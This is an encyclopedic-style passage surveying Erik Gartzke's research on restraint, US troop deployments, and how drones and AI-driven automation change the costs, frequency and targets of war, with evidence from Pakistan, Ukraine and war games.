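- **Patrick Hulme** writes about how far Congress can restrain a president who wants to use force. In "The Tyranny of Distance" (2020), Hulme and Gartzke linked the apparent decline in American military performance to how far from home the country fights.

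Gartzke's own study of conscription is also about what restrains leaders. Critics of volunteer armies say they make it easier for a government to go to war, yet earlier statistical studies had found that countries with volunteers fought less. Gartzke found that democracies are more likely to use force when their soldiers are volunteers, and autocracies when their soldiers are conscripts. He attributes this difference to the people able to block a leader's decisions, who play a different role in each system. The difference would be hidden in studies that put democracies and autocracies together.

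### Restraint, alliances and troops abroad

Gartzke has argued publicly for a more restrained American foreign policy. In 2020 he wrote about "the benefits of American disinterest in world affairs" in *The Hill*, and in another article he urged the United States to make up its mind about Taiwan. He is now a non-resident fellow at Defense Priorities, which promotes restraint, diplomacy and free trade and takes no money from US or foreign governments.

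According to the old tripwire theory, even a small American force in an allied country deters attack, because killing its soldiers would draw the United States into the war. Gartzke and Koji Kagotani examined this theory in papers that cPASS lists as unpublished typescripts. By the centre's account, the share of available American forces stationed in the country deters its rivals much more than the number of soldiers does.

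Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the United States has 200,000 troops available and keeps 10,000 of them, or 5%, in one country. If the total falls to 100,000 and the 10,000 stay, the share doubles to 10%. The United States is weaker overall, but it has shown more clearly which ally matters most to it. Gartzke concludes that American decline need not make the world less stable, as long as the United States makes its priorities clear.

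However, the shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so a government that raises one ally's share has to lower another's. If it makes its priorities clear, rivals can also see which allies matter least to it.

cPASS found that American forces near an ally but not on its territory were associated with less stability. This weakens the case for offshore balancing, a strategy favoured by some advocates of restraint, in which the United States keeps its forces out of allied countries and steps in only when it has to. Gartzke therefore favours a smaller American presence abroad that still includes troops on the ground in the countries the United States most wants to protect.

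These results are correlations, and governments do not station troops at random. The studies will understate how well troops deter if the United States sends more soldiers to the allies in greatest danger, and overstate it if more go to safer places.

Gartzke's other main argument about grand strategy comes from "The Capitalist Peace". In a book project called *The Futility of War*, he argues that modern powers gain little from seizing land or natural resources, because armies are expensive and such assets are relatively cheap. They do better by using their strength to influence the rules for how countries deal with one another. In 2025 he applied this idea to current politics in articles on the "misguided economics" of territorial ambition and on Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin's "outdated land fixation".

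Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a problem for this argument. Gartzke can reply that the invasion was a mistake, and the word "outdated" suggests that he would. But if leaders can keep making that mistake despite such losses, the theory is better at identifying what benefits states than at predicting what governments will do.

In 2026 he wrote mainly about the war with Iran. He wrote in July that the United States was headed for failure there because of a "cult of the offensive", and in August that "mowing the lawn", or striking an enemy again each time it recovers, was not a winning strategy.

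### The centre in 2026

Lawfare, a website about national security law, still listed Gartzke as the director of cPASS in July 2026. The centre's own website has changed little in recent years. In April 2026 its home page featured an interview with Gartzke about President Biden's March 2023 submarine talks in San Diego, and its newest listed publication was from July 2024. This is weak evidence about how much research the centre is doing, and Gartzke has continued to publish. Funding is a more serious concern. In 2017 the university said that cPASS would need more private support to keep going, and the Pentagon has since closed the programme that funded much of the centre's early research.

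## Military automation and AI, from 2014

In May 2014 Gartzke spoke at a defence research symposium in Portsmouth, England, about what happens to war when machines take the place of soldiers. He spoke on the subject again in Singapore that July, and *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) set out the full argument. The article is about remotely piloted vehicles, or drones, such as the American Predator and Reaper. Other writers had already considered how drones would change battles, but Gartzke asked how they would change a government's reasons for starting and ending wars. He and Lindsay returned to automation and the cost of fighting in the air-power chapter of *Elements of Deterrence* (2024).

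### What a war between machines can settle

In bargaining theory, two sides that disagree about their strength or resolve learn as they fight, and they can stop once they agree on how the rest of the war would go.

Gartzke illustrates this with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation. The computer works out who would have died in each simulated attack, and those citizens then walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet could endure, but not which had the better forces. It would also be unstable, because either government could gain by cheating and keeping its people alive.

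A war between robots shows whose machines are better, but a government that loses only machines has not shown how much it would sacrifice to win. Gartzke therefore expects automated wars to drag on.

Gartzke's point is about expendable machines, but some other kinds of automation might make a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In principle, a leader who hands a decision to a machine can no longer back down easily, so an opponent has less reason to suspect a bluff.

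### Cheaper wars and more of them

Gartzke's article contains no numerical model, but Fearon's model shows why lowering the cost of war is dangerous. In the earlier example, A had a 0.6 chance of winning and war cost each side 0.1, so both preferred to war any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. If machines cut the cost to 0.02 each, both sides prefer a split to war only when it gives A between 0.58 and 0.62, so the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04.

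A little over-optimism is then enough to prevent a deal. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.45, their estimates add up to 1.05. A will demand at least 0.58 and B at least 0.43, or 1.01 in total, which is more than there is to divide, so they fight. At the old costs they would have demanded 0.5 and 0.35, or 0.85 in total, which leaves room for a settlement.

Each war in this example wastes only a fifth as much as before, so wars could become more common and still do less damage overall. Gartzke doubts that the damage would stay so low, because the losing side will look for something more painful to attack.

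The article gives two answers on how often states will fight. In the abstract, Gartzke predicts that conflict will become more frequent but less definitive. Later, he writes that automation should mainly "relocate contests". The second answer follows from the reasoning in *War Is in the Error Term*. If everyone can see that a robot army would win, weaker states will give way without a fight. Fighting will move to places where the outcome is less obvious, including some that a powerful state once thought not worth a soldier's life.

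Coletta and Gartzke's corrected model from 2003 suggests that both answers can be right. In that model, war costs A $20 and B anything up to $50, and the chance of war is 30%. If A alone automates and its cost falls to $4, its best demand rises from $65 to $73 and the chance of war rises to 46%. If B automates as well, so that war costs it at most $10, A's best demand drops to $53 and the chance of war returns to 30%. A still doesn't know B's exact cost, but the range of possible costs is much narrower.

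That result applies when A is unsure only about B's costs of war. When the two sides disagree about who would win, as in the example above, lower costs make war more likely even if both sides have machines.

### An opponent with no soldiers to kill

A weak force usually cannot destroy a great power's army, but it can kill enough soldiers to make the war unpopular. Gartzke's example is the Somali warlord Muhamed Farrah Aidid, whose forces killed 18 Americans in Mogadishu in 1993 and so persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

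If the great power sends only machines, its opponent has no soldiers to hurt. Gartzke expects opponents who care little about the dispute to give in, and the rest to target other people, including the great power's leaders, its allies and eventually its civilians. He notes that the moral rule against attacking civilians favours whichever side has the better technology, so the weaker side has a strong reason to break it.

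Sending machines may itself encourage such attacks, because it suggests that the government is very sensitive to casualties and might not have fought at all if it had needed to risk soldiers. An opponent could reasonably conclude that a modest number of deaths would make the government quit.

This part of the argument depends on whether killing civilians makes governments give in. Often it makes them less willing to, as when the attacks of September 2001 led the United States to invade Afghanistan. Gartzke's logic explains why a desperate opponent might attack civilians, but it gives less reason to think the attacks would succeed.

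### When both sides send machines

Suppose A's robots destroy all of B's. B can still refuse to concede anything and can start building more robots. Gartzke compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when bombing wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him leave Kuwait. Even if A then destroyed B's factories, B could still refuse. Gartzke concludes that in any dispute B cares about deeply, A will be tempted to start killing people.

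He thinks something similar happened in the Second World War. British and American leaders hoped that bombers would spare them the casualties of trench warfare, and they planned to hit military targets. Their crews could rarely hit those targets accurately, and the Allies ended up bombing cities. Modern weapons are far more precise, but Gartzke argues that precision does not solve the problem if destroying equipment fails to change the enemy's mind.

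The loser's refusal to accept defeat matters only if the winner needs its consent, and conquest does not require consent. Iraq, for example, lost Kuwait in 1991 because ground troops drove its army out. If A's robots can take and hold the disputed territory, A does not need B to accept defeat and has less reason to attack B's civilians. The article also predicts that robots will become good at holding territory, which makes its prediction about civilians less certain.

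### Occupation abroad and repression at home

Bombers and submarines cannot control a crowd. An occupying army needs large numbers of soldiers, and Gartzke thinks the expense of maintaining them helped end European colonialism. Cheap ground robots could patrol streets and borders instead. He therefore expects automation to benefit armies more than navies or air forces, reversing an earlier trend.

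In the slides *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke makes a similar argument about machines that use AI. A state that wants something can make it, buy it or take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region's resources are worth 10 a year to a foreign power, which could buy them for 8. If occupying the region with soldiers costs 12 a year, the foreign power will buy the resources. If robots can occupy it for 5, the foreign power will be tempted to take them. Gartzke warns of a "second colonialist era", though he suggests that the motive would more often be strategy than resources.

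This prediction complicates Gartzke's argument in *The Futility of War* that modern powers gain little by seizing land, partly because armies are expensive. If armies become cheap, that reason disappears. The slides make an exception for knowledge work, which no government can force people to do well. An occupier would therefore gain more from a mine than from a software industry.

Governments could also use the same machines against their own citizens. The slides describe a government that takes what it can from the economy, shares the proceeds with its supporters and represses everyone else. It accepts democracy when repression would cost more than it brings in. AI surveillance, AI interrogation and robotic police would make repression cheaper. Automation in factories and armies would also make the government less dependent on ordinary people as workers and soldiers, so it would have less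 reason to keep them loyal.

In January 2020 Gartzke presented these ideas to Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), an analysis programme at the US Defense Department. According to SMA's summary of the talk, *Blood and Robots* (2020), he argued that automation would harden autocracies as well as threaten democracies. In the 2019 article he had called the link between automation and democracy "highly speculative".

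The claims about democracy depend on AI much more than the claims about war do. A remotely piloted drone is enough to keep soldiers out of danger. But a government that policed millions of people with remotely piloted machines would need many operators, who could refuse orders just as soldiers can. To avoid depending on them, it would need AI that could do their work.

Gartzke did not assume that AI could replace everyone. He pointed out in his slides that war requires a great deal of thought, and that adding machines has tended to increase the amount needed. Lindsay was more doubtful. In a 2023 article, he argued that AI works well in business because stable institutions provide good data and agreed goals, both of which are rare in war.

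Gartzke's public statements about AI concern its effects on war and government. He does not appear to have published anything on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), humans losing control of AI, or how governments should regulate it.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Researchers could test some of these ideas using the American drone campaign in Pakistan, the longest of its kind. In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) looked separately at strikes that killed civilians and strikes that killed militants. Civilian deaths had no discernible effect on terrorism, although many critics thought they caused it by angering people and helping militants to recruit. Strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets.

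Their explanation is that militants moved to the cities to escape the drones. The cities were unfamiliar to them and the government was stronger there, so they attacked civilians instead.

Gartzke's co-author Walsh had already suggested another motive in *Is Technology the Answer?* (2018). Walsh pointed out that most of these groups could not reach the United States, but that Pakistan's government was helping the Americans find targets. Militants could press it to stop by attacking Pakistani cities. This fits Gartzke's prediction that opponents would attack a great power's allies.

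Walsh's account also partly supports the prediction that machines lead governments to use force more widely. The United States increased its strikes in Pakistan from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, began hitting lower-ranking militants as well as leaders, and expanded the campaign to other countries. But strikes in Pakistan became less frequent after 2011, so governments do not always use more force when it becomes easier to use.

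Other research suggests that the drones reduced violence in the places they watched. In the year before the programme began, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* estimates that the programme reduced attacks by 9 to 13 a month and casualties by 51 to 86 a month. This finding is compatible with Gartzke and Walsh's result if some of the violence moved to the cities, but it makes the overall effect on Pakistan harder to judge.

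The effect of drone strikes on suicide attacks is hard to measure because the United States may strike more when militants are more active. *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, a working paper, addresses this problem by using the weather over North Waziristan, where the strikes took place. Clouds and rain there affect how often drones can attack but should have little to do with militants' plans elsewhere. The paper estimates that drone strikes caused a large short-run increase in suicide attacks across the country.

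This evidence does not prove Gartzke's explanation of why militants chose civilian targets. A study by the political scientist Anouk Rigterink supports a different explanation, in which killing a group's leader makes its lower ranks harder to control. According to Political Science Now's *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, the attacks that follow often hit civilians, which terrorist leaders typically do not want. The increase in attacks is larger in more centralised groups, and infighting often follows. If Rigterink is right, attacks on civilians are partly a sign that a group is disintegrating.

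Pakistan is also an imperfect test because Gartzke's starkest prediction is about a battlefield with no enemy soldiers. The militants there were fighting the Pakistani army as well as American drones, and they kept attacking government targets.

### Shooting down a drone

Gartzke expected rivals to use drones against each other almost continuously, at a level well below open war, and he worried that one of these skirmishes would escalate. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) gives reason to think that drones make escalation less likely.

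In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. To see whether the crew made the difference, Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to respond to a crisis in which an invented country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and the other three had lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

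All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes. The four that had lost a drone instead preferred diplomatic protests, threats or shows of force, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three whose crews had died.

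Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. On average, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

These results support Gartzke's view that losing a machine does not hurt a government enough to change much. They also suggest that he worried too much about escalation, at least for a single incident and for American officers. But governments may shoot down drones more readily if they expect no serious response, and Lin-Greenberg found evidence of this in another war game. Drones may therefore lead to more clashes, each with less risk, which is close to Gartzke's forecast of frequent, low-intensity conflict.

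### Iran and Ukraine

Gartzke wrote in the 2019 article that "victory from the air requires the active assistance of the loser." The 2026 war with Iran appears to support this. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judged that strategic air power had failed again there, even with the help of AI. But bombing by crewed aircraft has often failed in the same way, so the war is better evidence about air power in general than about automation.

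The war in Ukraine comes closer to one in which both sides have machines. Russia and Ukraine use drones on an enormous scale, and Russia has repeatedly sent them against Ukrainian cities, as one would expect from Gartzke's theory. But both countries also have very large armies in the field, so a lack of human targets on the battlefield cannot be the reason Russia attacked civilians.
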